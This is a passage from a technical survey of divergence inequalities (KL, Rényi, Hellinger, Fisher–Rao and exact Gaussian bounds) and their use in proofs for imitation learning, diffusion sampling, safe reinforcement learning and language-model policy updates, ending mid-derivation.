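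Rényi divergences also add over independent coordinates. For dependent steps, they have a composition rule that resembles the chain rule for KL but takes the worst case over histories at each step instead of the average. In the earlier example where the second toss happens only after heads, this rule counts that toss in full instead of at half weight. It gives D_2 ≤ 0.575, while the exact value is 0.511. The gap is larger when a rare history makes the next step's divergence much larger than usual.

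When no formula exists, a numerical calculation may be enough. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (2026) reduces its Rényi bound for training models with noisy gradients to maximising a function of one variable. For some training settings, this gives stronger privacy guarantees than an analysis using a different family of divergences. In other cases, the algorithm already comes with a suitable guarantee. For example, *Exact simulation of diffusions and improved algorithms for log-concave sampling* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) analyses its sampler directly in Rényi divergence.

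A proof that has only a KL bound on the second link can still use the inequality if it also has an upper bound on the density ratio. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that D_(1+η)(Q||R) ≤ 2KL(Q||R) for η = 1/(1 + D_∞(Q||R)). Setting λ = η gives

KL(P||R) ≤ (2 + D_∞(Q||R)) KL(P||Q) + 2KL(Q||R).

For Bullock's coins, Q/R is at most 2.5 and the bound is 0.604. This is slightly better than the 0.617 obtained through TV and about half the 1.24 obtained through Hellinger distance. For the coins with L = 10⁶, the bound is about 7,400 nats, ten times the true divergence, because D_∞(Q||R) is about a million.

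If R is a model the learner can modify, smoothing R can provide the missing ratio bound. On a finite set, smoothing can also keep every probability above some m > 0. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* shows that KL then obeys a triangle inequality up to a constant factor that depends on m.

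## Small divergences: the Fisher metric and the exact bound for Gaussians

When the distributions in a chain are close members of a smooth family, KL divergence is approximately a quadratic form given by the Fisher metric. Two links with divergences ε₁ and ε₂ then give an end-to-end divergence of at most about (√ε₁ + √ε₂)². This requires no Rényi bound on either link, but a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the distributions are close enough for the approximation to hold.

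### The quadratic form

Let P_θ be a family of distributions that varies smoothly with a parameter θ, and change θ by a small amount δ. Taylor's theorem gives

log P_(θ+δ) ≈ log P_θ + δᵀ∇log P_θ + ½ δᵀ(∇² log P_θ)δ.

KL(P_θ||P_(θ+δ)) is the average of log P_θ − log P_(θ+δ) under P_θ. The linear term averages to zero, because Σ P_θ ∇log P_θ = Σ ∇P_θ, and the total probability is always 1. This leaves

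KL(P_θ||P_(θ+δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

where the Fisher information matrix F is the average of −∇² log P_θ under P_θ. The reverse divergence has the same leading term, so small divergences within the family are nearly symmetric.

For a coin with heads probability p, the Fisher information F is 1/(p(1 − p)). The KL divergence between coins with p = 0.5 and p = 0.51 is therefore about ½ × 0.01² × 4 = 0.0002 nats.

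If F is constant, √(δᵀFδ) is the Euclidean length of δ after a linear change of coordinates, so it obeys the triangle inequality. Since √(2KL) is approximately this length, it obeys the triangle inequality to leading order.

### Fisher–Rao distance

F generally varies from point to point. The Fisher–Rao distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them, where each tiny step is measured with the F at that point and the lengths are added up. This distance is a metric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality exactly.

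For distributions P and Q on a finite set of outcomes, the Fisher–Rao distance is d = 2 arccos Σ√(PQ) if the path between them may pass through any distribution. This is twice the angle between the vectors with entries √P and √Q. The Hellinger distance H is the straight-line distance between the same two vectors, so H = 2 sin(d/4), and chaining with either distance works in much the same way.

For Bullock's coins, with heads probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the links have Fisher–Rao lengths of 0.524 and 0.404. These add up exactly to the end-to-end distance d = 0.927, because the middle coin lies on the shortest path between the other two. The end-to-end KL divergence is 0.511, while d²/2 is only 0.430, so d²/2 is an estimate of KL and not an upper bound. Turning a bound on d into a bound on KL requires the same control of density ratios as for Hellinger distance.

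### Natural gradient and TRPO

The quadratic form is also used to choose how far to move a model in one training step. Suppose g is the gradient of the objective and the step s may cost at most c nats. Replacing KL with its approximation gives the problem of maximising gᵀs subject to ½ sᵀFs ≤ c, whose solution is

s = √(2c/(gᵀF⁻¹g)) F⁻¹g.

The direction F⁻¹g is called the natural gradient. To leading order, it gives the largest improvement per unit of KL, however the family is parameterized.

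Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses this quadratic constraint. It then checks the actual KL divergence and shortens the step if necessary.

A coin example shows why the check matters. Let the parameter be the log-odds of heads, so F = p(1 − p), and limit the KL divergence of each step to 0.01 nats. For a fair coin, the formula gives a step of 0.283 in log-odds, and the actual divergence is 0.00997 nats. For a coin with p = 0.001, the formula gives a step of 4.47. If that step makes heads more likely, p rises to 0.081 and the divergence is 0.079 nats, about eight times the limit.

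*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem in algorithms that must also keep an agent's expected cost below a limit. Several of these algorithms replace the constraints with low-order Taylor expansions, whose errors can lead to constraint violations in practice.

### When the approximation is valid

Let t be the density ratio P/Q. KL(P||Q) is the average under Q of t log t − t + 1, and ½χ²(P||Q) is the average under Q of ½(t − 1)². If the parameters are the outcome probabilities, ½χ²(P||Q) equals the Fisher quadratic form with F taken at Q, so the error of the Fisher approximation to KL(P||Q) is the average under Q of the difference between these two functions of t.

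Sason and Verdú observe that (t log t − t + 1)/(t − 1)² decreases as t grows, from 1 at t = 0 to ½ at t = 1 and then toward 0. So if every ratio P/Q lies between 1 − η and 1 + η, with η at most ½, then ½χ²(P||Q) approximates KL(P||Q) with an error of at most η/2 times ½χ²(P||Q). With η = 0.1, the error is at most 5% of ½χ²(P||Q). *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) gives two-sided bounds of this kind for other f-divergences.

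The same condition gives an explicit bound for a chain. Suppose P/Q, Q/R and P/R all lie between 1 − η and 1 + η at every outcome, with η ≤ ½. If the links have divergences of at most ε₁ and ε₂, then

KL(P||R) ≤ (1 + 2.5η)(√ε₁ + √ε₂)².

The proof starts by dividing every squared difference by R. By the ordinary triangle inequality, the square root of Σ(P − R)²/R is at most the sum of the square roots of Σ(P − Q)²/R and Σ(Q − R)²/R. Replacing R with Q in the denominator of the first term of that sum introduces a factor of at most 1 + η. Converting between χ² and KL introduces the remaining factors, and the combined factor, (1 + η/2)(1 + η)/(1 − η/3), is at most 1 + 2.5η.

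The probability ratios must be near 1, and small absolute differences don't guarantee this. Suppose coin Q lands heads with probability q and coin P with probability 2q. As q shrinks, the total variation distance between them approaches 0, but the ratio of their heads probabilities stays at 2.

| q | p | KL(P‖Q) | Quadratic estimate | Estimate too large by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0444 | 0.0556 | 25% |
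| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00391 | 0.00505 | 29% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0000386 | 0.0000500 | 29% |

Sason and Verdú use coins of this kind, with a general ratio ν in place of 2, to show that their inequalities between divergences are best possible. As q goes to zero, KL/χ² tends to the value of the function above at t = ν, not at t = 1. With ν = 10, the quadratic estimate is almost three times too large. With ν = ½, it is too small by about a fifth, which is a worse error in a proof that uses the estimate as an upper bound.

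The error can be far larger if a proof evaluates F at the first distribution instead of the last. For the coins with L = 10⁶, the heads probabilities of P and R differ by less than 0.001. The quadratic estimate of KL(P||R) with F evaluated at P is 0.00036 nats, but the true value is about 724 nats. A proof about natural latents, discussed later, failed at this expansion.

### The exact bound for Gaussians

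Gaussians have a bound that holds for links of any size and needs no condition on density ratios. Zhang, Pan and colleagues proved the first version in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2023). For three Gaussians with small link divergences ε₁ and ε₂, the end-to-end divergence is less than 3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), plus terms negligible in comparison. The bound does not depend on the dimension.

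In February 2026, Xiao and colleagues found the exact supremum. If the links have divergences Δ₁ and Δ₂, the largest possible end-to-end divergence is

½[w(2Δ₁) − 1][w(2Δ₂) − 1] + Δ₁ + Δ₂,

where w(t) is the larger solution of x − log x = 1 + t. For small links this is (√ε₁ + √ε₂)² to leading order, as the Fisher metric predicts.

The three Gaussians that attain the bound have the same mean. In coordinates that make the middle one a standard normal, the first has variance w(2Δ₁) in one direction and the last has variance 1/w(2Δ₂) in that same direction. In every other direction, all three have variance 1. The variance in the first direction therefore shrinks at both steps, and the first Gaussian often produces values that are very unlikely under the last.

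If two one-dimensional Gaussians have the same mean and the first has v times the variance of the second, the KL divergence is ½(v − log v − 1). So w(2Δ) is the variance ratio above 1 at which the divergence is Δ. These ratios multiply along the chain, and substituting v = w(2Δ₁)w(2Δ₂) into this formula gives the supremum.

The table compares bounds for two equal links. The second column is the divergence when both links shift the mean in the same direction. The last column uses Zhang and colleagues' full formula, which applies to links of any size.

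| Each link | Mean shifts only | Exact supremum | 2023 bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0041 | 0.0085 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0428 | 0.097 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.498 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 4 | 8.14 | 138 |

Changing the means or the variances makes almost no difference to the result when each link is 0.001 nats, but at 1 nat per link, shrinking the variance gives twice the divergence of shifting the mean.

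### How the proof works

Xiao and colleagues' proof builds on the 2023 argument:

1. An invertible linear map turns the middle Gaussian into a standard normal. Applying the same invertible map to both distributions leaves their KL divergence unchanged, so this loses no generality.
2. Each link's divergence is the sum of a part due to its covariance and a part due to its mean. The proof fixes how much of each link goes to each part, and maximises the two parts of the end-to-end divergence separately.
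3. For the means, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the worst case is two shifts in the same direction, along the axis where the last Gaussian is narrowest.
4. For the covariances, concentrating all the change in one direction is at least as bad as spreading it over several. This is why the dimension does not appear in the result.
5. The worst cases for the means and the covariances can occur together, so their sum is attainable for each way of dividing the links.
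6. It remains to choose the division. The total has no critical point in the interior of the allowed region, so its maximum is on the boundary. Checking the edges leaves two candidates, one that spends everything on the means and one that spends everything on the covariances. The second is always larger, because w(t) − 1 > √(2t) for every t > 0.

The 2023 proof relaxed the constraints, and its full formula adds the largest possible covariance part to the largest possible mean part, as if each could account for the full divergence of both links. For small links this doubles the bound, to 2(√ε₁ + √ε₂)². The published form, 3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), equals this when ε₁ = ε₂ and is somewhat looser otherwise.

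### Longer chains and reversed links

Because variance ratios multiply, the exact supremum extends to any number of links. For Gaussians, log w(2KL) obeys the triangle inequality exactly, although it is not symmetric. To bound the KL divergence across a chain, we can add this quantity over the links and convert the sum S back to KL with ½(e^S − S − 1).

For ten links of 0.01 nats each, the small-link approximation n²ε gives 1 nat, but the exact supremum is 2.0. For twenty links, the approximation gives 4 nats and the supremum is 21.6. The supremum eventually grows exponentially with the number of links, because each link can divide the variance by the same factor. If the covariances can change, n²ε is therefore reliable only while the total divergence is small.

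A proof sometimes bounds the KL divergence of a Gaussian link in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues show that if KL(N₁||N₂) ≤ ε, then KL(N₂||N₁) is at most ε + 2ε^1.5 plus smaller terms. If the first is 0.01 nats, the second is at most 0.0115. The direction matters more for larger divergences. If one direction is 1 nat, the exact bounds on the other are 0.36 and 7.56.

### Safe reinforcement learning

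Liu and colleagues' algorithm trains an agent to earn reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit. Each iteration first computes the best action distribution that meets the cost limit and lies within a fixed KL radius of the current policy. It then trains the policy to match this distribution, with a second KL limit on how far the policy can move. The first step has a solution only if some distribution within the radius meets the cost limit.

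Suppose the policy was safe two updates ago and has since moved by at most ε nats per update. The old policy is still within the radius if the radius exceeds the largest possible divergence across both updates. Liu and colleagues used a preprint of the Gaussian bound to extend their guarantee from one update to several. For two updates of at most ε each, that bound is 8ε to leading order, and Xiao and colleagues' result halves it to 4ε.

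With a radius of 0.1 nats, the permitted update rises from 0.0125 to 0.025 nats. These figures ignore higher-order terms. The exact supremum for two links of 0.025 nats is 0.111 nats, so a strict guarantee allows updates of only about 0.0225 nats.

### An arbitrary first distribution

*Optimal Stability of KL Divergence under Gaussian Perturbations* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) removed the requirement that all three distributions be Gaussian. Let P be any distribution with a finite second moment, and let N₁ and N₂ be Gaussians with KL(N₁||N₂) ≤ ε. For small ε, KL(P||N₂) is at least KL(P||N₁) minus a term of order √ε.

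The difference KL(P||N₂) − KL(P||N₁) is the average of log(N₁/N₂) under P, so the proof only has to bound this average. Since N₁ and N₂ are Gaussian, log(N₁/N₂) is a quadratic polynomial in x. If KL(N₁||N₂) ≤ ε, the means and covariances of N₁ and N₂ are close, so every coefficient of the polynomial is at most of order √ε. P has a finite second moment, so the absolute value of the average is also at most of order √ε. This bounds the difference between KL(P||N₂) and KL(P||N₁) in both directions.

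Three Gaussians with variance 1 show that the rate is optimal. If P has mean 2, N₁ has mean 0 and N₂ has mean √(2ε), then KL(P||N₁) is 2 nats and KL(P||N₂) is 2 − 2√(2ε) + ε. When ε = 0.01, KL(P||N₂) is 1.73 nats, so replacing N₁ with N₂ reduces the divergence by 0.27 nats even though KL(N₁||N₂) is only 0.01.

Pan and colleagues suggest using the result to show that a policy stays far from a known unsafe action distribution after a small update. This works for one update, but the losses add up over many. In the example above, 141 updates of 0.0001 nats each, all towards P, would remove almost all of the 2 nats, although the updates' divergences sum to only 0.014 nats.

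The constant in front of √ε also depends on P. Suppose N₁ is a standard normal and N₂ has the same mean but a smaller variance, with KL(N₁||N₂) = 0.01. If P has mean 0 and variance 10,000, then KL(P||N₂) exceeds KL(P||N₁) by more than 1,000 nats. A proof that uses this result therefore needs a bound on P's second moment that holds for every P the theorem covers.

### Detecting unfamiliar data

Both Gaussian results came from a puzzle about flow-based models, which learn an invertible map from data to a space where the training data should look like a standard normal. One such model, Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, assigns higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to its training images. But sampling from it doesn't produce house numbers.

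Zhang and colleagues explain this with the relaxed triangle inequality, assuming that the mapped datasets are roughly Gaussian. The map preserves KL divergence, so the mapped photographs are far from the mapped house numbers, and training makes the mapped photographs close to the standard normal. If the standard normal were also close to the mapped house numbers, the mapped photographs would have to be close to the mapped house numbers too, which is a contradiction. A detector based on this analysis, given groups of five images, averaged 99.7% AUROC (a standard measure of accuracy) over 14 pairs of datasets, compared with 90.6% for an earlier method.

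Pan and colleagues drop the assumption that the mapped unfamiliar data are Gaussian. They conclude that the KL divergence from these data to the standard normal is large, and that this explains why sampling fails to generate them. The first conclusion follows from their theorem, but the second needs further argument. Suppose 99.9% of the mapped unfamiliar data follow the standard normal exactly and the remaining 0.1% follow a normal distribution centred 100 standard deviations away. The divergence is about 5 nats, yet samples from the standard normal would nearly always look like the unfamiliar data.

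### Why the Gaussian bounds do not transfer to rare outcomes

The Gaussian proof first transforms the middle distribution into a standard normal without changing any divergence. Categorical distributions, which assign a probability to each of a finite list of outcomes, have no such transformation. For example, relabelling the outcomes of a coin that lands heads once in a hundred million tosses cannot make it fair, so a bound proved with a fair coin as the middle distribution does not apply to the biased one.

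The log density ratio is also much less constrained for categorical distributions than for Gaussians. For Gaussians it is a quadratic polynomial, and a small KL(Q||R) forces all its coefficients to be small. For categorical distributions it can still be huge at rare outcomes, as it is for the coins with L = 10⁶. Two Gaussian links of 0.01 nats give at most 0.043 nats end to end, while these coins give 724 nats.

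Mixtures of Gaussians have the same problem, because their weights form a categorical distribution. If the components are far enough apart, the divergence between two mixtures with the same components nearly equals the divergence between their weights. Language models choose each token from a categorical distribution, so the Gaussian results do not apply to the policy improvement bounds discussed later either.

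## Learning-theory bounds: imitation and sampling

The tools described so far can change how fast a bound improves with more data or computation, as well as its constants. Imitation learning and sampling are good test cases because small errors at each step can build up over a long sequence, and because researchers have analysed the same algorithms with several of these tools.

### Imitating a deterministic expert

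In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert from n recorded trajectories, each listing the states and the expert's actions over T steps. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner picks the policy in a finite class Π with the smallest log loss, which is the sum of −log π(action | state) over all recorded steps. Language models learn next-token prediction in the same way. The total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and R, and the learner's regret is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's.

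Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse this method at the level of whole trajectories. Let P* and P_π be the distributions over trajectories when the expert and the policy π act. The environment's own randomness is the same under every policy, so the smallest log loss belongs to the P_π that gives the recordings the highest likelihood. If Π contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy π̂ satisfies

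H²(P*,P_π̂) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The proof takes three steps:

1. For a fixed π, multiply √(P_π/P*) over the n recorded trajectories. The expected value of this product is (1 − H²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nH²/2).
2. By Markov's inequality and a union bound over Π, with probability at least 1 − δ no policy's product exceeds its own e^(−nH²/2) by more than a factor of |Π|/δ.
3. The learned policy has at least the expert's likelihood, so its product is at least 1. Taking logarithms gives the result.

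With 1,000 policies, 10,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, H² is at most 0.00198, however long the trajectories are. The same argument cannot bound KL. Suppose a policy in Π never takes an action that the expert takes once in a million trajectories. The recordings will probably not rule this policy out. The missing action adds only about 10⁻⁶ to H², but it makes KL(P*||P_π) infinite.

When the expert is deterministic, H² also bounds the regret. Let ρ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's actions at least once in a trajectory. Each trajectory without a departure is at most as likely under the learner as under the expert. These trajectories have total probability 1 under the expert and 1 − ρ under the learner, so TV(P*,P_π̂) = ρ, and the regret is at most Rρ. A departure has probability 0 under P* and ρ under P_π̂, so the data processing inequality gives H² ≥ (√ρ − 0)² =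 ρ, and the regret is at most R·H². Foster and colleagues obtain 4R·H² by a similar argument.

In general TV can be as large as about H, but here it is at most H². The table shows the difference this makes for T = 100. The last two rows assume that the proof controls each step separately, with H² averaging 0.00198 per step over the states the expert visits.

| What the proof controls | Regret bound | Growth for fixed R | R = 1 | R = 100 |
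| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H² of whole trajectories | R·H² | 1/n | 0.0020 | 0.20 |
| TV of whole trajectories | R·H | 1/√n | 0.045 | 4.5 |
| H² of each step, then a sum | RT·H² | T/n | 0.20 | 20 |
| TV of each step, then a sum | RT·H | T/√n | vacuous | vacuous |

The third row has the same rate as the classical analysis of learners that minimise the number of wrong actions. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so that R = T, the number of trajectories needed to reach a given regret is proportional to T² under that analysis, but only to T under the trajectory-level bound.

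The extra factor can return if the policy class is large. If the learner may choose any of 1,000 policies independently at each of the 100 steps, |Π| is 1000^100, and log|Π| rises from 6.9 to 691. The bound on H² then becomes 0.139, and the number of trajectories needed when R = T is again of order T².

For policies shared across steps, the rate T/n is the best possible. Foster and colleagues prove that with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every learner has an expected regret of at least a constant times T/n on some problem. To see why, suppose each trajectory has a 1/n chance of staying in a rare state throughout, and the two policies disagree only there. With probability about 0.37, the recordings contain no such trajectory and the learner has to guess. A wrong guess leads to a regret of up to T whenever the rare state occurs.

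### Experts that act at random

A stochastic expert makes the fast rate impossible. Suppose the expert picks between two actions by flipping a fair coin, and the learner flips a coin with heads probability 0.5 + η. The total variation distance (TV) is then η, while the squared Hellinger distance H² is about η². TV is therefore about H, so a regret bound has to be of order H, or 1/√n.

The constant in front can still be much smaller than R. Define the cost of an action as the reward the expert expects to lose by taking it once and then returning to its usual policy, compared with its average choice in that state. Let Δ be the sum of these costs along a trajectory. The regret is exactly the average of Δ under the learner. Under the expert, Δ averages to zero and has some variance σ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any quantity f differs between two distributions P and Q by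 at most

√(2(E_P f² + E_Q f²))·H(P,Q).

The lemma in the paper has 1/2 in place of 2, which is too small if P and Q share no outcomes and f is 1 on P's outcomes and −1 on Q's. Applying the inequality with 2 to Δ gives a regret of order σH, provided that Δ² is not much larger under the learner than under the expert. Foster and colleagues handle that condition by cutting Δ off once it exceeds about R log n, which adds a term of order R log(n)·H².

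If the expert is deterministic, σ = 0 and the bound recovers the fast rate, up to a logarithm. If no single action changes the expected reward by more than 1, σ² is at most T. For T = R = 100, σH is then at most 0.45, while converting to TV gives RH = 4.5. With 10,000 trajectories, the added term could be just as large, but it shrinks faster as n grows.

The dependence on σ is also optimal. When each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, for any σ² from T to T² there is a problem on which every learner's regret is at least a constant times σ/√n with probability at least 1/8. At σ = T, this again requires T² trajectories. Both lower bounds hold even for learners that can query the expert during training.

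In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards rescaled so that R stayed fixed, regret did not grow noticeably with T. It did grow on a bracket-matching task, which Foster and colleagues attribute to the more complex policy that longer sequences require.

### When no policy matches the expert

All of this assumes that the class contains the expert's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that without this assumption, the quality of a model trained with log loss can degrade as sequences get longer.

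Suppose, for example, that the class contains two policies and T = 100. Policy A matches the expert except in a situation that arises in one trajectory in a thousand, where it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of e^(−5). Policy B matches the expert in that situation but is off by 0.004 nats per step everywhere else.

| | KL(P*‖P_π) | H² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 0.5 | 0.002 |
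| Policy B | 0.4 | 0.19 |

With unlimited data, log loss selects the policy with the smaller KL divergence. That is B, although its H² is about 95 times larger.

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue for measuring both the result and the best available policy in KL over whole sequences. Up to constant factors, they bound the learner's KL divergence by the smallest one in the class plus

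(TG + 1) log(|Π|/δ)/n,

where G is the largest log ratio between the expert's and a policy's probability for a single action. (For a different policy at each step, Π stands for the choices at one step, and the logarithm gains a factor of T inside.) The first term has no factor of T because the chain rule for KL is exact. Squared Hellinger distances only approximately add up. Their sum over the steps can be T times the squared distance between whole sequences, and proofs that work step by step can lose this factor.

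The drawback is that the second term grows linearly in T. With T = 100, G = 5 and the earlier figures, it is about 0.5 nats before constants. Xu and colleagues prove that this linear growth is unavoidable. They still consider it a good tradeoff, since more data shrinks the second term but not the first.

They also call the factor of T in the Hellinger analysis an artefact of the metric, which seems too strong. Policy B has the smallest KL divergence in the example, so a learner that returns it satisfies their bound. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees only a TV of at most 0.45, while policy A has a TV of 0.001. The factor of T now appears in the KL divergence of policy A, which is 250 times its H².

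### Diffusion models: noise, time steps and score

Diffusion models generate images and other data by reversing a process that gradually adds Gaussian noise. Let q be the data distribution and q_t the distribution after adding noise for time t. Running the process backwards from time τ requires the score, the gradient of log q_t. In practice the sampler only approximates the exact reverse process, because it starts from a standard Gaussian γ instead of q_τ, uses a learned score, and updates that score only at discrete time steps.

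To separate these errors, proofs use three distributions over whole paths: the exact reverse process Q, the sampler A_q started from the correct distribution q_τ, and the real sampler A_γ started from γ. Girsanov's theorem, in effect the chain rule for KL in continuous time, gives KL(Q||A_q). Over a short interval dt, both processes add Gaussian noise of variance 2dt, and a score error of size e shifts the mean by 2e·dt. This shift adds e²dt nats to the divergence, so KL(Q||A_q) is the expected integral of e² along the path. The expectation is over Q, where the training loss also measures the score error.

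Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, then apply Pinsker's inequality to each link and use the triangle inequality for TV. If the score changes by at most L times the distance moved, the sampler has N steps of size h, and the root mean squared score error is ε_s, then

TV(output, q) ≲ √KL(q||γ)·e^(−τ) + (L√(dh) + Lmh)√τ + ε_s√τ,

where d is the dimension, m² is the mean squared length of the data vectors and ≲ hides a constant. The three terms are the errors from the starting noise, the time steps and the score. Reaching a TV of ε takes about L²d/ε² steps, ignoring logarithms.

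Benton, De Bortoli and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization*, stay in KL. The ratio between the densities of A_q and A_γ depends only on the starting point, and Q and A_q have the same distribution there. The cross term is therefore zero, and

KL(Q||A_γ) = KL(Q||A_q) + KL(q_τ||γ).

By the data processing inequality, this bound on whole paths also holds for their endpoints. The sampler stops slightly early, at noise time δ, so the bound is on KL(q_δ||output), where q_δ is the distribution of slightly noised data. About d log²(1/δ)/ε² steps reduce this divergence to ε², and the score no longer has to be Lipschitz.

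With only two links, adding KL divergences before applying Pinsker's inequality tightens a TV bound by at most a factor of √2, so it explains little of this improvement. The improvement comes mainly from Benton and colleagues' finer analysis of the time steps, which reduced an earlier KL bound from d² to d. But their KL bound is stronger than a TV bound, and it holds even for data concentrated on a lower-dimensional surface, where the TV between the output and the unnoised data is always 1.

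Working in KL can also increase the number of steps required. The KL divergence between whole paths can be of order d times the step size even if the distributions of the final points are much closer, so this method cannot guarantee a TV of ε with fewer than about d/ε² steps. *O(d/T) Convergence Theory for Diffusion Probabilistic Models under Minimal Assumptions* (2024) tracks TV directly from step to step and needs only about d/ε steps.

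### From Wasserstein distance to KL

Path-based bounds can be far too large because they don't account for cancellation between errors at different steps. Suppose each exact step adds a standard normal variable, and each step of the algorithm adds a normal variable with mean 0.01 and variance 1.09. After 1,000 steps from the same point, the KL divergence between the final positions is 0.052 nats, but the divergence between the whole paths is 1.96. The bias accumulates and contributes 0.05 nats to both figures. The extra variance contributes 1.91 nats over the paths but only 0.002 at the end, because the random errors mostly cancel.

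The 2-Wasserstein distance W₂ captures this cancellation. It is the smallest root mean squared distance between samples from two distributions, over all ways of pairing them, and it is a metric. Altschuler and Chewi's *Shifted Composition III* converts errors measured this way into a final KL bound. Take one exact step from x and another from y, and one step of the algorithm from x. The theorem assumes that for all x and y these can be paired so that:

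- the algorithm's mean is within w of the exact mean from x (the weak error), and its root mean squared distance from the exact step is at most s (the strong error);
- the two exact steps end at most L|x − y| apart, and their displacements differ by at most γ|x − y|, both in root mean square;
- the KL divergence of the exact step from x relative to the exact step from y is at most c|x − y|² (regularity);
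- the KL divergence of the algorithm's step from x relative to the exact step from y is at most c′|x − y|² + b² (cross-regularity).

If L = 1, and the algorithm starts from μ and the exact process from ν, then after N steps

KL(algorithm||exact) ≲ (c + c′)[W₂²(μ,ν)/N + s² log N + N(w + γs)²] + b².

The weak error is multiplied by N, but the strong error only by log N when γ = 0, as in the example.

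The proof introduces a third process that starts where the exact process does. Before each step except the last, it moves part of the way towards the algorithm's position and then takes an exact step. Before the last step, it moves all the way and then takes the algorithm's step. By regularity, each move of length r contributes at most cr² nats to the KL bound, and a modified chain rule adds these contributions. The proof uses the triangle inequality only for W₂, to track the remaining gap. It doesn't need one for KL because the third process and the algorithm have exactly the same final distribution.

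For example, suppose two random walks with standard normal steps start a distance of 1 apart. The KL divergence between their paths is infinite because the starting points differ. Closing the gap with a single shift gives a bound of 0.5 nats, but closing it with a shift of 0.01 at each of 100 steps gives 100 × ½ × 0.01² = 0.005 nats. This equals the exact divergence between the walks' positions after 100 steps.

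The moves also help if exact steps push nearby points apart. With L = 1.01, a gap grows by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 steps, which makes a bound that uses W₂ alone too large to be useful. By contrast, the error terms in the KL bound grow only in proportion to N.

Cross-regularity is the hardest condition to check, but some condition like it is necessary. If the algorithm's last step added no noise, its output could be close to the target in W₂ and still have infinite KL divergence. Only the last step has to satisfy cross-regularity, so a designer can replace that step with one from a simpler algorithm.

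### What the framework improved

Altschuler and Chewi apply the theorem to Langevin sampling, which follows the gradient of a target's log density while adding noise. The randomized midpoint method evaluates this gradient at a random time within each step. Because it uses noise from later in the step, the standard Girsanov argument doesn't apply. For strongly log-concave targets, earlier bounds for this method were only in W₂. The new theorem gives a KL divergence of ε² after about √d/ε steps, compared with d/ε² for the basic Langevin method. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, these are 1,000 and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the basic method, an older proof based on convex optimisation gives a better dependence on how unevenly the target is stretched.

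*Shifted Composition IV* (2025) extends the framework to underdamped Langevin dynamics, where noise enters only through a velocity variable. *Dimension-Independent Convergence of Underdamped Langevin Monte Carlo in KL Divergence* (2026) uses the framework to prove bounds that do not grow with the dimension, and links the exact process to its target with the Donsker–Varadhan formula. *Error estimates for tamed Euler and Randomized Euler schemes for SDEs* (2026) covers processes whose drift is only locally Lipschitz, with versions for KL and TV. *Analysis of Langevin midpoint methods using an anticipative Girsanov theorem* (2025) instead extends Girsanov's theorem to midpoint methods, but this direct approach does not reach the sharp rates.

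That last assessment comes from Zhang, Boffi and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Sublinear iterations can suffice even for DDPMs*, brought the framework back to diffusion models. It combines a randomized midpoint with the usual noisy sampler, and the resulting method needs only about √d/ε steps, provided the learned score is smooth enough. The table compares the pairs of distributions that the three diffusion proofs control.

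| Proof | First distribution | Second distribution | Guarantee | Steps, ignoring logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | output | data | TV ≤ ε | L²d/ε² |
| Benton and colleagues | slightly noised data | output | KL ≤ ε² | d/ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues | a distribution within ε of the data in W₂ | output | KL ≤ ε² | √d/ε |

The last two guarantees do not bound KL(data||output). If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface and the output has a density, that divergence is infinite, no matter how close the intermediate distribution is to both.

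## Policy updates over long token sequences

Small errors at each step also build up when reinforcement learning trains a language model. One copy of the model, the rollout policy μ, generates responses, and a grader scores them. An optimiser uses the scores to adjust a second copy, the policy π. The two copies always differ a little. Trainers usually take several gradient steps on each batch of responses, so π moves away from the μ that generated them. Even with identical weights, the fast software that generates text rounds numbers differently from the training software. In mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many subnetworks, a rounding difference can change the route. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives an example where this lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.001.

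A proof that an update improves π has to use samples from μ, and the responses can be thousands of tokens long.

### The surrogate objective and its error

Let R be the score of a response, between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the average score when π writes the response. Let ρ_t be the probability of the token at position t under π, divided by its probability under μ. Reweighting samples from μ gives the exact change in the average score,

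J(π) − J(μ) = E_μ[R(ρ_1ρ_2⋯ρ_T − 1)],

but a product of thousands of ratios is usually too noisy to estimate. Training algorithms instead maximise a surrogate,

L = E_μ[R Σ (ρ_t − 1)],

which has the same gradient when π = μ. If the error J(π) − J(μ) − L is at most B in absolute value, then any update with L > B is a real improvement.

The error has an exact form. The context at position t is the prompt and the first t − 1 tokens. For a given context, let g_t be the change in expected score from sampling the next token from π instead of μ, with all later tokens sampled from μ.

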